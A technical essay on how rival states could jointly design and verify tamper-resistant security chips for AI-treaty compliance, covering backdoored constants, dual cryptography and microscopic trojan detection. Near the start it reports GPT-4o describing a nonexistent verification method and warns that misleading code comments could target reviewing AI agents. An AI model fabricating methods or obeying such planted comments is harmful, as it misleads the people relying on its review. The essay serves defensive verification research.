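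Answers from AI models still need an independent check. *VeriChat* (Saha, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that found a planted key leak in a small AES component and confirmed it with a formal tool, but the paper also shows GPT-4o describing a verification method that does not exist. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports an automated workflow that tested one module of Nvidia's open-source AI accelerator and found that the module forwarded requests without checking the sender's privileges. Whether that is a vulnerability depends on which parts of the finished chip can reach the module.

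These tools also help attackers, and a state with better models may see flaws that its rival misses. A hostile contributor might also target the reviewing model. MacDonald and colleagues assume that the code contains no comments written to mislead their agents, but warn that this may not hold for contributions from strangers.

### The case of Dual_EC_DRBG

The random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG shows how little a published weakness need look like one. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included it in a standard as one of four ways to stretch a short random seed into a long stream of numbers. It relied on two fixed points on an elliptic curve, $P$ and $Q$. NIST printed both but did not explain how anyone had chosen $Q$. From its secret state $s_i$, the generator computes an output and its next state:

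$$r_i = x(s_i Q), \qquad s_{i+1} = x(s_i P)$$

where $x$ takes the first coordinate of a point. The generator drops the top 16 bits of $r_i$ before releasing it.

Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number $d$ such that $P = dQ$. That person can take one output, try all 65,536 values of the missing bits, and recover the point $s_i Q$ as one of the candidates. Multiplying it by $d$ gives $s_i P$, whose first coordinate is the generator's next state. They can find the right candidate by checking against the next output, and can then predict every later number. Anyone else would have to work out $d$ from $P$ and $Q$, and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

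Two Microsoft employees, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, explained this at a cryptography conference in August 2007, about a year after publication. They did not claim that anybody had $d$, which nobody could have proved from the standard. NIST kept the generator and did not advise against using it until September 2013, after press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden. It later removed the generator from the standard. RSA Security had made the generator the default in a widely used software library in 2004, before NIST's standard appeared, and kept it as the default until 2013. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper disclosed unauthorised code in its firewalls. Outside researchers found that somebody had replaced the $Q$ in Juniper's version of the generator with a different point.

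Public reviewers quickly found that the Dual_EC_DRBG random-number generator could contain a backdoor, but they had no power to get the generator withdrawn. A state negotiating over a shared chip would have that power. It could refuse to sign, without proving that a backdoor existed, until both sides had generated a new value for the constant $Q$ by a procedure that each could repeat. This remedy works only if someone notices that the choice of $Q$ needs an explanation.

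### The case for secrecy in tamper protection

Cryptographers generally assume that an enemy knows everything about a system except the key. A compromised key is easy to replace, and they can estimate how much computation it would take to guess a new one. Physical defences often have no equivalent of a key. An attacker who knows where a chip's light sensors are, or what voltage triggers an alarm, can plan around them, while one who doesn't must destroy samples to find out. Laboratories that certify smart cards under the international Common Criteria scheme therefore rate an attack as harder if it requires confidential design information. The circuits that remain closed in Earl Grey include the sensors in its Analog Sensor Top.

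Secrecy protects a chip less well against a state, which could install thousands of the chips and spend years taking some of them apart. Secrecy also favours whichever side designed the secret part. Aarne and Petrie argue that subtle weaknesses may be harder to spot in physical defences than in cryptography, because the science is less established. Rival experts therefore have reason to examine the physical defences very closely.

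A Prover needs to inspect the tamper protection for hidden functions, but the Prover is also the party the protection is meant to keep out. Sharing the design in confidence would hide it from criminals and other countries but not from the Prover. Designers can reduce this problem by making the protection depend on fresh secrets inside each chip. For example, a wire mesh over the circuits can carry an unpredictable signal that the chip generates and checks. Knowing the wiring is then less useful, although an attacker with the right equipment might still bridge a section of the mesh and cut through it there.

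### What a hostile state can learn from a published design

Someone who buys a Chromebook will never read Earl Grey's RTL, so publishing it means the buyer trusts a loose group of reviewers and maintainers instead of one vendor. This is reasonable because nearly everyone in the group wants the flaws fixed.

A hostile state has less reason to trust that group, and less need to, because its own experts can study the design in private for as long as they like. They can scan the code with models running on their own computers, and they can write their own properties and prove them against the RTL without trusting the designers. This lets them rule out crude backdoors in the published logic, such as an undocumented command that releases keys or an unexplained second recipient for reports. But they can't infer that no serious flaw remains, because each audit and scan of Caliptra has missed many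 problems that the next one found.

Neither government can count on the other to report the flaws it finds. A government that discovers how to forge an attestation might save the method for its own use as a Prover. Its rival could find and use the same flaw, but a government confident that its experts or models were better might accept that risk. Each government would therefore have to plan for the possibility that the other knows of a weakness it has missed.

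One sensible response is to remove features so that reviewers have less to check. Kisliakov and colleagues advised Caliptra's developers to remove the host's access to the shared hashing circuit. Two of the Caliptra flaws disclosed in the summer of 2026, the unchecked update location and the wrongly checked return value, were in code for installing updates without a full restart. Cloud companies value that feature because it keeps servers running, but a treaty chip could do without it.

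## Designing a security chip jointly

An engineer who helps design a chip can ask the other designers why they chose each constant and setting, while someone reviewing the finished design has to guess. Aarne and Petrie consider three ways rival states could agree on a design. They could adopt an existing design after an international review, design a new one together, or combine overlapping parts from each side. The last might mean two security processors, one from each bloc, whose outputs have to match.

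Adopting an existing design looks cheapest, and Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to begin with a stopgap standard based on what already exists. They doubt that commercial designs would be adequate for long, because manufacturers rush chips to market, plan for attackers weaker than states, and often tie the security circuits to their other proprietary systems. Open projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra avoid many of these problems but have limited resources, which governments could easily supplement. The remaining worry is that someone may have planted a subtle weakness in the design.

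Reviewers or joint designers could demand the justifications that Aarne and Petrie call for, but doing so probably works better during design. Someone who chose a parameter for a secret reason can usually invent a respectable reason afterwards. This is harder when a rival's engineers are proposing alternatives and asking what is wrong with each one.

### Agreeing on the attacker

A joint design would start from a threat model, a document that lists who might attack the chip, with what resources and for what purpose. A treaty's threat model has to treat each member state as a possible attacker in two roles, Prover and Verifier. Caliptra's threat model leaves out attackers who open the chip's package, so states that adopted Caliptra would have to find every design choice that relies on the package staying closed.

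Choosing a threat model is also partly a political decision. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* distinguishes covert adversaries, who tamper only if they can hide it, from overt ones, who don't mind being caught. A tamper-evident enclosure deters covert adversaries, but to stop overt ones, the enclosure has to disable the AI chip when it detects tampering. The states must therefore decide whether to accept hardware that can destroy itself before anyone can start designing the enclosure.

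Governments are unlikely to be candid when they negotiate a shared threat model. Asking for protection against an unfamiliar attack reveals that a government knows of it, and a government that hopes to use such an attack will not mention it. The agreed model may therefore omit the methods that each side values most.

### Reasons, constants and random numbers

OpenTitan already records some of its decisions in roughly the way a joint project would need. *Landing SPHINCS+ on OpenTitan* describes a written proposal from December 2022 to add SPHINCS+, the scheme that became SLH-DSA, to the boot process. The proposal set out the prototype's results and how much labour, boot time and code size the change was expected to require. The project also had to decide whether the new signature should replace the old one. It chose to require both, partly because the new code was untried. A rival state could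 check the figures in such a record and dispute the reasoning.

Constants need a stricter rule, because an unexplained number can hide a backdoor, as the point $Q$ in Dual_EC_DRBG could. Designers often derive constants from a public formula. The 64 round constants of the hash function SHA-256, for instance, come from the cube roots of the first 64 prime numbers, and anyone can recompute them. But a formula gives little comfort if its author could choose it after seeing the results. Suppose a designer knows a secret attack that works on one elliptic curve in every few thousand. With 16 respectable starting numbers (π, √2 and so on), 8 hash functions, 8 ways of turning digits into bytes and 8 ways of moving on to the next candidate, the designer has

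$$16 \times 8 \times 8 \times 8 = 8192$$

innocent-looking formulas to try, and can publish one that gives a weak curve.

The two states should therefore fix the formula first and then feed it a random number that neither controls. State A picks a 256-bit random number $a$ and publishes $H(\text{A} \,\|\, a)$, where $H$ is a hash function. State B picks $b$ and publishes $H(\text{B} \,\|\, b)$. These commitments fix both choices without revealing them. Once both are public, each state reveals its number, checks the other's against the commitment, and computes

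$$s = a \oplus b$$

where $\oplus$ gives a 1 wherever the two numbers differ and a 0 wherever they agree. If either state chose its number at random, every value of $s$ is equally likely, whatever the other did. The states' names are in the commitments for a reason. Without them, B could copy A's commitment, wait for A to reveal $a$, reveal the same number, and force $s$ to zero.

The state that reveals second can still cheat by refusing to reveal. It knows $s$ before its rival does, so if it could abandon the exercise $n$ times without penalty, it could choose among $n+1$ results. An agreement would have to treat a refusal as a breach.

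Both sides must also contribute to the chips' secret keys, but they must keep these contributions secret. If the Prover contributes $a$ and the Verifier contributes $b$, the chip can compute its root secret as $F(u, a \,\|\, b)$, where $u$ comes from its own noise circuit and $F$ is a keyed hash. A Prover that had rigged the noise circuit would know $u$ and $a$ but not $b$. The Verifier would have to load $b$ at the factory, under supervision, before the Prover took possession of the chip. A chip with a trojan might not use either contribution, so the method helps only if the chip conforms to its design.

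### Tests and builds that each side can repeat

Each side could write its own software model of the chip from the specification, without seeing the other's. A computer would then feed the same millions of random inputs to both models and the RTL. Any difference in the outputs would mean that somebody had made a mistake or that the specification was ambiguous. Each side could also hold back some tests until the design was final, so that nobody could tune the design to pass them.

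Harack and colleagues compare this kind of collaboration, which American and Soviet technical teams practised for nuclear verification, with fully public development. They argue that even two great powers might miss something, so outsiders should also examine the design and earn large bounties for the flaws they find. Paying only the first person to report a given flaw would encourage quick reporting, though an intelligence agency might still pay the finder more to keep it secret.

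Neither state should have to run firmware that the other compiled. In a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source code with the same compiler and settings gets an identical file. Ordinary builds often differ because the compiler records the date or the folder in which it ran, so engineers have to remove this information. With a reproducible build, China and the United States could each compile Earl Grey's 32-kilobyte boot ROM, compare all 262,144 bits, and look for the same bits in the chip's layout.

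A dishonest compiler would give both states the same bad file. To test the compiler, each state compiles its source code with an unrelated compiler that the state chooses, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the final file is identical to the suspect compiler, the suspect compiler corresponds to its source code, unless the unrelated compiler contains a matching backdoor.

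This test needs the compiler's source code, but the leading programs that turn RTL into gates are closed-source products of American companies. The United States briefly restricted sales of such software to China in 2025. Each side could instead use its own equivalence checker, a program that proves a list of gates computes the same function as the RTL. But the proof would still succeed if the software that produced the gates had removed a redundant defence, because the remaining gates would compute the same function.

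### Parts that suit later review

These methods work well for logic and firmware, and Aarne and Petrie think existing designs for both could be adapted and reviewed afterwards. They think the enclosure may need close collaboration from the start, because nobody can prove that it will keep out every tool. Its strength depends on materials, glue, wire spacing and alarm settings. Engineers can only try the attacks they know, and the state that designed the enclosure may know another. The noise circuit probably belongs in the same category as the enclosure, since it is analogue and a rigged one can pass every statistical test.

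If the states can't collaborate that closely, each bloc could design the enclosures around the other's AI chips. Each would then want an enclosure that its rival could not open. Aarne and Petrie reject this arrangement for the guarantee processor, because the bloc that designed the processor could hide in it a way to restrict its rival's chips.

### American and Chinese cryptography

Choosing the cryptography is likely to be the hardest concrete decision, because each government has its own standards. OpenTitan and Caliptra use algorithms standardised by NIST, including ECDSA for signatures, SHA-2 for hashing and AES for encryption. China's counterparts are SM2, SM3 and SM4. *Introduction to Next-generation Commercial Cryptographic Algorithms Program (NGCC)* (2026), a slide presentation by the Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards, which runs China's standards programme, lists all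 three as international ISO standards too, so foreign experts can study them.

The two sets of algorithms are technically similar. SM2, like ECDSA, uses elliptic curves, and its signatures are also usually 64 bytes long. SM3 produces 256-bit hashes, as SHA-256 does. SM4 has a 128-bit key, while AES also allows 256-bit keys. A chip that combined ECDSA with SM2 would satisfy both governments, but a large quantum computer could forge both signatures.

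SM4 may also face a legal obstacle. The institute defines commercial cryptography as cryptography for protecting information that involves no state secrets. A guarantee processor in a Chinese military data centre would handle state secrets, so SM4 might not satisfy China's rules there.

OpenTitan and Caliptra can use NIST's finished standards, including ML-DSA and ML-KEM, to protect against quantum computers. China is still choosing its own standards. It opened its programme in February 2025 and accepted public-key and hash proposals until mid-2026. According to experts cited in The Quantum Insider's *China Launches Its Own Quantum-Resistant Encryption Standards, Bypassing US Efforts*, Beijing fears American backdoors and wants technological self-reliance. *China likely to have standards for post-quantum crytography in 3 years* (Chen, 2026) reports a leading expert's forecast that would put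 the Chinese standards at about 2029.

In *NGCC Round 1*, Ivezic (2026) counted 104 public findings on the Chinese candidates in three days of review. An AI-assisted search found coding errors on the first day, and researchers broke five of the designs outright on the second. A public competition is meant to expose such flaws, but they are also a reason not to rely on a young algorithm alone. In the Chinese text of its slides, the institute reserves the right to modify the winning algorithms, but the English text omits this clause. A treaty partner would want a written reason for any such change.

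Some cryptographic schemes can't be labelled simply as Chinese or American. Yuchen Wang's *PQC in China and the development of PQC in Tongsuo* credits Jintai Ding of Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University as a co-inventor of ML-KEM and of two signature schemes, SNOVA and UOV. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) lists both signature schemes among the nine that remain in a further American competition. A scheme with Chinese inventors and an American selection process might be easier for both governments to accept.

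### Requiring both families

The states could also use both sets of algorithms at once. Suppose a chip signs every report with ML-DSA and again with SM2, and the Verifier accepts the report $t$ only if both signatures are valid:

$$\text{accept}(t) = V_1(p_1, t, \sigma_1) \;\wedge\; V_2(p_2, t, \sigma_2)$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the chip's public keys, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the signatures, each $V$ is a signature check, and $\wedge$ means "and". A forger has to break both schemes. If the Verifier accepted either signature alone, perhaps for compatibility with older chips, a forger would need to break only the weaker scheme.

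The report also has to contain two measurement records, one made with SHA-2 and one with SM3. OpenTitan's boot ROM checks two signatures on new firmware, but checks both against a single SHA-256 digest. If somebody wrote a malicious program with the same digest as an approved one, both signatures would be valid for the malicious program too.

The same approach works for encryption. The chip and a remote computer agree on one secret, $k_1$, using ML-KEM and another, $k_2$, using SM2's key exchange. They then compute a session key

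$$K = F_1(k_1, c) \oplus F_2(k_2, c)$$

where $c$ is a record of all the messages in both exchanges, and $F_1$ and $F_2$ are keyed hashes built from SHA-2 and SM3. An eavesdropper who learns $k_1$ can compute the first term but still lacks the second, which hides $K$ completely.

The table shows what a failure in one place would allow, assuming that the chip follows this scheme and everything else holds.

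| What fails | Could someone forge a report? | Could someone read the encrypted traffic? |
|---|---|---|
| One signature scheme | No | No |
| One method of key agreement | No | No |
| SHA-2 or SM3, but not both | No | No |
| The cipher that encrypts the data with $K$ | No | Yes, unless a second cipher encrypts it again |
| A random number generator that supplies all the keys | Yes | Yes |

Harack and colleagues propose encrypting sensitive data, such as a newly trained model, in two layers, one with a key from the Prover and one with a key from the Verifier, so that neither can open it until verification is complete.

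Signing each report with two schemes protects the Verifier better than the Prover. Forging a report requires breaking both schemes, but a hidden channel in either one is enough to leak the Prover's secrets. The second scheme also gives the Prover more code and circuitry to examine.

A second signature adds little data. A signature from ML-DSA-87, the strongest version, is 4,627 bytes, so an SM2 signature adds 1.4%. A second post-quantum signature of the same size would bring the total to about 9 kilobytes. If a million guarantee processors each sent 10 kilobytes an hour, the Verifier would receive 10 gigabytes an hour, which an ordinary home internet connection could carry. For firmware, the Shanghai chip company Espressif (2026) describes a prototype that adds 4 kilobytes for an ECDSA signature and 8 kilobytes for a post-quantum one. The second signature covers both the firmware and the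 first signature, so nobody can replace the first without invalidating the second.

A chip that reports once an hour can tolerate slow signatures. ML-DSA signs by trial and error. With ML-DSA-87, each attempt succeeds about 26% of the time, so a signature takes four attempts on average, and about one in a hundred takes 16 or more. Signing with SM2 as well adds more time. Speed matters more when encrypting the data that flows between AI chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that a modern network controller handles up to 800 gigabits a second, and a second cipher would need another set of circuits that could match that speed.

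### Replacing a broken algorithm

Confidence in a cryptographic algorithm can change quickly. On 5 December 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are mathematical, have always existed and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose. They named no algorithms, and according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026), they will not publish their methods.

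A few days earlier, Anthropic had published separate papers on lattices, the mathematics behind ML-DSA and ML-KEM. One describes a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems about structured lattices far faster than any known before. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded that the algorithm does not break the American standards, but it expects the attack to improve. In March, according to Fine Day Radio's *China Expected to Set New Encryption Standards Within 3 Years, Expert Predicts*, the Chinese cryptographer Wang Xiaoyun had warned that standards built on structured lattices "have some degree of security degradation". Wang prefers lattices without that structure, though they need much larger keys.

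A chip that used ML-DSA and SM2 together would still have at least one sound signature after the December findings, whether or not they concern elliptic curves. But a quantum computer could forge SM2 signatures and might one day run an improved lattice attack against ML-DSA. SLH-DSA would be a safer partner for ML-DSA against quantum attacks because it relies only on a hash function, and Chinese engineers could in principle use SM3 for that function. However, its signatures are larger, at 7,856 bytes in one common version, and *Future of PQC on OpenTitan* acknowledges that it signs slowly.

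Designers who cannot predict which algorithm will fail have to make the algorithms replaceable, but some parts of a chip cannot be replaced. *Post-Quantum Secure Boot on OpenTitan* points out that a chip may serve for up to 20 years, and the boot ROM's signature check cannot change in that time. OpenTitan's latest description of the boot process, apparently written for Earl Grey 2, lists four key slots for ECDSA and four for ML-DSA-87. These let the manufacturer invalidate a stolen key in chips it has not yet made, but adding an algorithm would require a new ROM. According to CHIPS Alliance, Caliptra's boot ROM offers some choice, pairing an elliptic-curve key with a key for either ML-DSA or LMS, an older hash-based scheme.

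Specialised circuits can also be hard to repurpose. Bisheh-Niasar, Karabulut and colleagues (2026) built Adams Bridge, the accelerator in Caliptra, specifically for lattice cryptography. If that cryptography were broken, much of the circuitry would be useless. OpenTitan's accelerator is programmable and could run a different algorithm, though more slowly than a dedicated circuit.

The means of replacement can itself be attacked. OpenTitan's latest boot process requires ML-DSA-87 signatures unless someone has disabled the check in one-time-programmable memory. This option may be useful to a manufacturer, but a factory could use it to ship chips that check only ECDSA signatures, so a Verifier would have to confirm the setting in every chip.

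The December disclosure also suggests how a dispute might begin. The United States might tell China to remove an algorithm from the shared chip at once but refuse to say what is wrong with it. China couldn't tell whether the warning was honest or an attempt to move it to an algorithm that American analysts can break. If China delayed, it might leave a real vulnerability in place. The states could let either side demand an additional signature but require both to agree before removing one, since an extra compulsory signature cannot make reports easier to forge. Both would still have to review the new code for leaks, and Aarne and Petrie would have all the approving states sign each firmware update anyway.

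### Delay, secrecy and ageing

Joint design is slow. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that building mutual confidence in a data centre's hardware might take years of collaboration. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* set a 2027 target for large-scale deployment, in time for the large data centres planned for the late 2020s. A new joint design could hardly meet that target. States can shorten the wait by starting before they have a treaty. Harack and colleagues note that work on the equipment for verifying the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles began years before it was signed. States could use Aarne and Petrie's stopgap standard in the meantime, provided they rely on it only for claims where they can tolerate an error.

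Security services may object that joint work on the enclosure would teach a rival how to protect its own equipment or break into theirs. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* reports that only four devices on sale hold the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for such protection. Their makers, IBM and Private Machines, publish little about how the protection works. Governments may have better methods that they would never share. The teams could restrict themselves to civilian research, much as Britain and Norway designed a nuclear inspection device without sharing weapon secrets. The enclosure might then be weaker than one either state could build alone, but neither would reveal its best defences.

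An agreed design also becomes less secure over time, as attackers improve their lasers and AI models find more flaws. Once two governments have approved every line, each will be reluctant to reopen the work. New firmware can fix some of the weaknesses, but a stronger wire mesh requires new hardware. The states could schedule a new generation of the chip every few years and begin designing it before the previous one shipped. Each generation would need its own review, and the older chips would stay in data centres until somebody replaced them.

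## Comparing a finished chip with its published layout

Even if two governments agree on every line of a chip's RTL, they still need to check that the foundry manufactured that design. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) lists "proof of fabrication", a way to verify that a chip matches its open design, as a research challenge. The most direct test is to take a finished chip apart, photograph it with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the layout. This destroys the chip and requires access to the layout. Neither OpenTitan nor Caliptra publishes one, so the states would have to obtain a layout in confidence or build a joint chip whose layout they could share.

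### Where a chip can depart from its source

Even a chip that nobody has tampered with contains much that is not in the RTL, and a saboteur could hide a change there. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), a study for Germany's cybersecurity innovation agency, follows a design from specification to finished product and counts every contact with an outside party or its tools as a vulnerability.

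Design software chooses the gates, so a corrupted version could add some of its own. Chip companies also buy ready-made blocks from other firms. Some of these arrive as code that a reviewer can read, but memories and analogue circuits usually arrive as finished layouts. An outside design house may then do the placement and routing. It adds a network of buffers to distribute the clock signal, and often scan chains, which connect the chip's storage elements in series so that the factory can read out its internal state and find defects. Scan chains would also make it easier for an attacker to extract a secret key.

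The foundry edits the layout too, and most of its edits are legitimate. It fills empty areas with dummy metal to keep each layer flat, and it adjusts the outlines on the masks to compensate for the blurring of light. The chip will therefore differ from the published layout in many places even if nobody has cheated, and someone at the foundry or mask shop could hide a malicious edit among those differences. Someone could also change only the doping, the traces of other elements that the foundry implants in silicon to control how it conducts, without moving any wires.

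Last, an assembly plant could seal the wrong die in the package. Counterfeiters already do something similar for money. In 2010, prosecutors charged the chip broker VisionTech with selling fake chips, many of them destined for safety-critical and military systems (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans*, 2014). An inspector who opens the package can easily spot an unrelated die, but not a near-copy of the right one.

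### From RTL to layout

Nobody can compare RTL with a photograph directly, so inspectors need a chain of comparisons. The link from RTL to gate list is pure mathematics. A digital chip keeps its state in flip-flops, each of which stores one bit, and at every tick of the clock some logic decides what each flip-flop will store next. An equivalence checker pairs the flip-flops in the RTL with those in the gate list and compares the logic in front of them. Let $f$ be that logic according to the RTL, $g$ the same logic as built from gates, and $x$ all the bits that feed into it. The checker searches for an $x$ such that

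$$f(x) \oplus g(x) = 1$$

which would mean that the two disagree. If the RTL asks for "$a$ or $b$ but not both", for instance, the gates might compute $(a \lor b) \land \lnot(a \land b)$, and a person can confirm in four lines that the two always agree. Logic with 100 inputs has $2^{100}$ cases, so the checker uses a solver that rules out large groups of cases at once. If no disagreement exists for any flip-flop or output, the gate list behaves exactly as the RTL does from the same starting state.

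The proof doesn't cover the scan chains. Since the RTL doesn't contain them, engineers normally tell the checker to assume that test mode is off. Inspectors then have to establish separately that a chip in service can't enter test mode. They also need a separate check that the gate list still contains every duplicated defence against fault attacks.

Software compares the gate list with the layout by first identifying a transistor wherever a strip of gate material crosses active silicon. It then follows the wires, groups the transistors into gates, and checks that the resulting circuit has the same gates and connections as the list. Chip designers routinely run this check before sending a layout to the foundry. A foreign government could repeat the check only if it had the foundry's rules for recognising devices and the transistor-level drawings of every standard cell.

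Those confidential files may themselves contain a trojan. *LIB-TRAP* (2026) describes one drawn into an ordinary buffer cell. Because the foundry supplies the cell library, the trojan would be in both the reference layout and the chip, and a perfect match would confirm only that the foundry had built the chip as drawn. The remedy is to review the library itself. A library typically has a few hundred types of cell, so a team of experts could study all the drawings if the foundry let them.

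The table sets out what each comparison requires and what could get past it.

| Comparison | Files needed beyond the public RTL | Changes that could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| RTL with gate list | Gate list; logical description of each cell | A stripped-out defence; misuse of test mode |
| Gate list with layout | Layout; cell drawings; device-recognition rules from the PDK | A trojan inside a library cell or a closed block |
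| Layout with chip, lowest layer only | Name and position of each cell | Rewiring in the layers above; altered doping; exchange of look-alike cells |
| Layout with chip, all layers | Full layout, including the foundry's fill | Altered doping, unless the laboratory images it specially |

### Taking the chip apart

*SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) surveys 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering and describes the usual procedure. Technicians first dissolve the plastic package with acid to free the die. They often cut through one chip to see how thick each layer is and what it contains. They then strip another chip layer by layer with polishing, chemicals or ion beams, and photograph each layer before removing it. If they remove too little, residue hides the circuit, and if they remove too much, they erase part of it.

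An electron microscope captures only a small patch of the chip at a time. Software stitches thousands of overlapping images into a mosaic of each layer, then aligns the mosaics so that the vias (the vertical connections) meet the right wires. Recognition software marks the wires, vias and transistors, and another program traces them to recover a gate list. Neural networks mark these structures better than older image-processing methods, according to *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026), but noise and uneven image quality still cause mistakes.

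A drawing recovered from pictures of a chip's metal layers is awkward to compare with the original layout because it contains no transistors. In *Comparing Circuit Connectivity Between All-Metal GDS Layouts*, Harris, Larson and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories found that commercial design tools are designed for layouts with transistors, so they had to extend the tools to compare the wiring alone.

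Karadağ and colleagues conclude that perfect results require several samples of the same chip, because a mistake in preparing a sample can't be undone, and that people will still have to correct the software's output by hand. In a treaty inspection, an analyst who can see the official layout while making corrections may change a real difference into a match, so analysts would be wise to finish their corrections before anyone opens the layout.

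### The 2023 experiment

A shorter method for chips built from standard cells is to examine only the lowest layer, where the transistors are. Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023) on four chips made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office took part. Moos had designed the chips, so the team had both the silicon and the design files. They couldn't alter finished chips, so Moos altered the files instead, which created the same kind of mismatch. He made ten changes at random positions in each file. Four imitated a foundry replacing filler with a logic cell, and six imitated a foundry replacing one logic cell with another. Across the four files, he changed 40 of 3.4 million cells.

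The other half of the team didn't know where the changes were. They milled the package open from below, etched away the silicon with choline hydroxide, and photographed the lowest layer from the back. The mosaic of the 65-nanometre chip alone consists of 4,225 pictures, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*. They aligned the mosaic with the design file by shifting, rotating and scaling it, and also corrected for perspective because small stitching errors had bent it into a slight trapezoid. This let them cut out the picture of every cell and label it with the name in the file.

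Two programs examined the pictures. One looked for vias in places where the file listed filler, which has none. The other used one example of each cell type as a template and flagged any cell with the same label that looked different. Together they found 37 of the 40 changes. The three they missed were all replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. The programs also raised 517 false alarms, 360 of them on that chip. Dust and debris caused 161 of the 517.

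The false alarms are less of a problem than the misses. Photographing the chip from the back does not destroy it, so an analyst can return to a flagged cell, clean it and take a better picture. Checking 360 cells out of nearly 1.5 million is manageable. The perfect detection scores on the older nodes come from few trials. A method that caught only 61% of replaced cells would still find six out of six about one time in twenty.

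The shortcut is attractive for a treaty because it needs the name and position of each cell but not the drawing inside it, since the template comes from the chip. Puschner and colleagues were able to publish their pictures together with reduced design files. A foundry that would refuse to hand over its library might agree to give inspectors a file of that kind. However, inspectors would not notice if the foundry had altered every copy of a cell type, because the copies would still match one another. They also can't see the wiring above the cells, so they would miss a rerouted wire if every cell stayed in place. Puschner and colleagues assumed that the original layout was free of backdoors.

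### Cells that look alike

Random replacements are a lenient test, because a competent saboteur would choose a replacement that looks like the original. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, re-examined the 2023 pictures to find out how many pairs of cells look alike, and whether the misses at 28 nanometres came from poor pictures or from the cells themselves.

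They reduced each cell to the positions of its vias. To get rid of dust and noise, they overlaid up to 50 copies of each cell type and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them. For two types of cell with via patterns $A$ and $B$, they then computed the similarity

$$S(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which is the number of vias in matching positions divided by the number of distinct positions in the two patterns together. If 12 positions out of 16 match, the score is 0.75. A score of 1 means that the vias can't distinguish the cells at all, however good the microscope.

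At 28 nanometres, the researchers found five pairs of cells that had a similarity score of 1 but compute different things. The 90- and 40-nanometre libraries had one such pair each. The 65-nanometre library had none, though its closest pair scored 0.97. Nearly all the closest pairs were opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a bit on unchanged, and an inverter, which flips it. Pairs were also more alike on average at 28 nanometres, scoring 0.5 against roughly 0.35 to 0.37 for the older nodes. Better images would help with noise, but some of the difficulty comes from how similar the cells are.

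Dorschel and colleagues also tried their method on the replaced cells from 2023. The method flags a cell when another type fits the picture clearly better than the type named in the file.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells examined | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found, 2023 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms about added cells, 2023 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
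| Replaced cells found, 2023 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms about replaced cells, 2023 | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Replaced cells found, 2026 method | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| False alarms about replaced cells, 2026 method | 30 | over 5,000 | 16 | 91 |

The new method found everything, including the three cells that the earlier one had missed. At 65 nanometres, however, it raised many false alarms because bright specks in the images resemble vias. Dorschel and colleagues suggest using both methods together, but even that does not help with the pairs that score 1. When they simulated swapping the cells in those pairs, the new method missed most of the swaps.

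Swapping a few cells can seriously compromise a chip's security. Dorschel and colleagues laid out the Ibex processor, which runs Earl Grey's software, and exchanged two cells in the 28-nanometre version and three in the 65-nanometre version. In simulation, the altered processor treated all software as fully privileged. They did not manufacture either chip. A tester would detect such a simple change as soon as they ran a program that the processor should refuse. A change activated only by a secret trigger would pass such tests, but it would require altering many more cells, giving an inspector more chances to spot one.

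The defence is easy to add if the designers think of it in time. Dorschel and colleagues told the layout software to avoid the nine cell types involved in the five identical pairs at 28 nanometres. The chip's area grew by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. A saboteur could still insert one of the forbidden cells, but it would no longer look identical to any cell in the design. States designing a chip jointly could write this rule into the specification. Earl Grey is already in production, so somebody would have to check which cells its layout uses.

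### Changes in doping

In 2013, Becker and colleagues first described a trojan that changes the type of doping in a few of a chip's existing transistors, so that a gate gives a constant output whatever its input. It adds nothing to the chip, and all the wiring and gate material stays as designed. In one example, they modified a design derived from the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, so that its 128-bit outputs had only as much unpredictability as the attacker chose to leave. With 32 bits left, an ordinary computer could try all of the roughly four billion possibilities. The altered generator still passed its built-in self-test and NIST's statistical tests. An attestation key from such a generator would be worthless, and neither testing nor ordinary microscopy would reveal the change.

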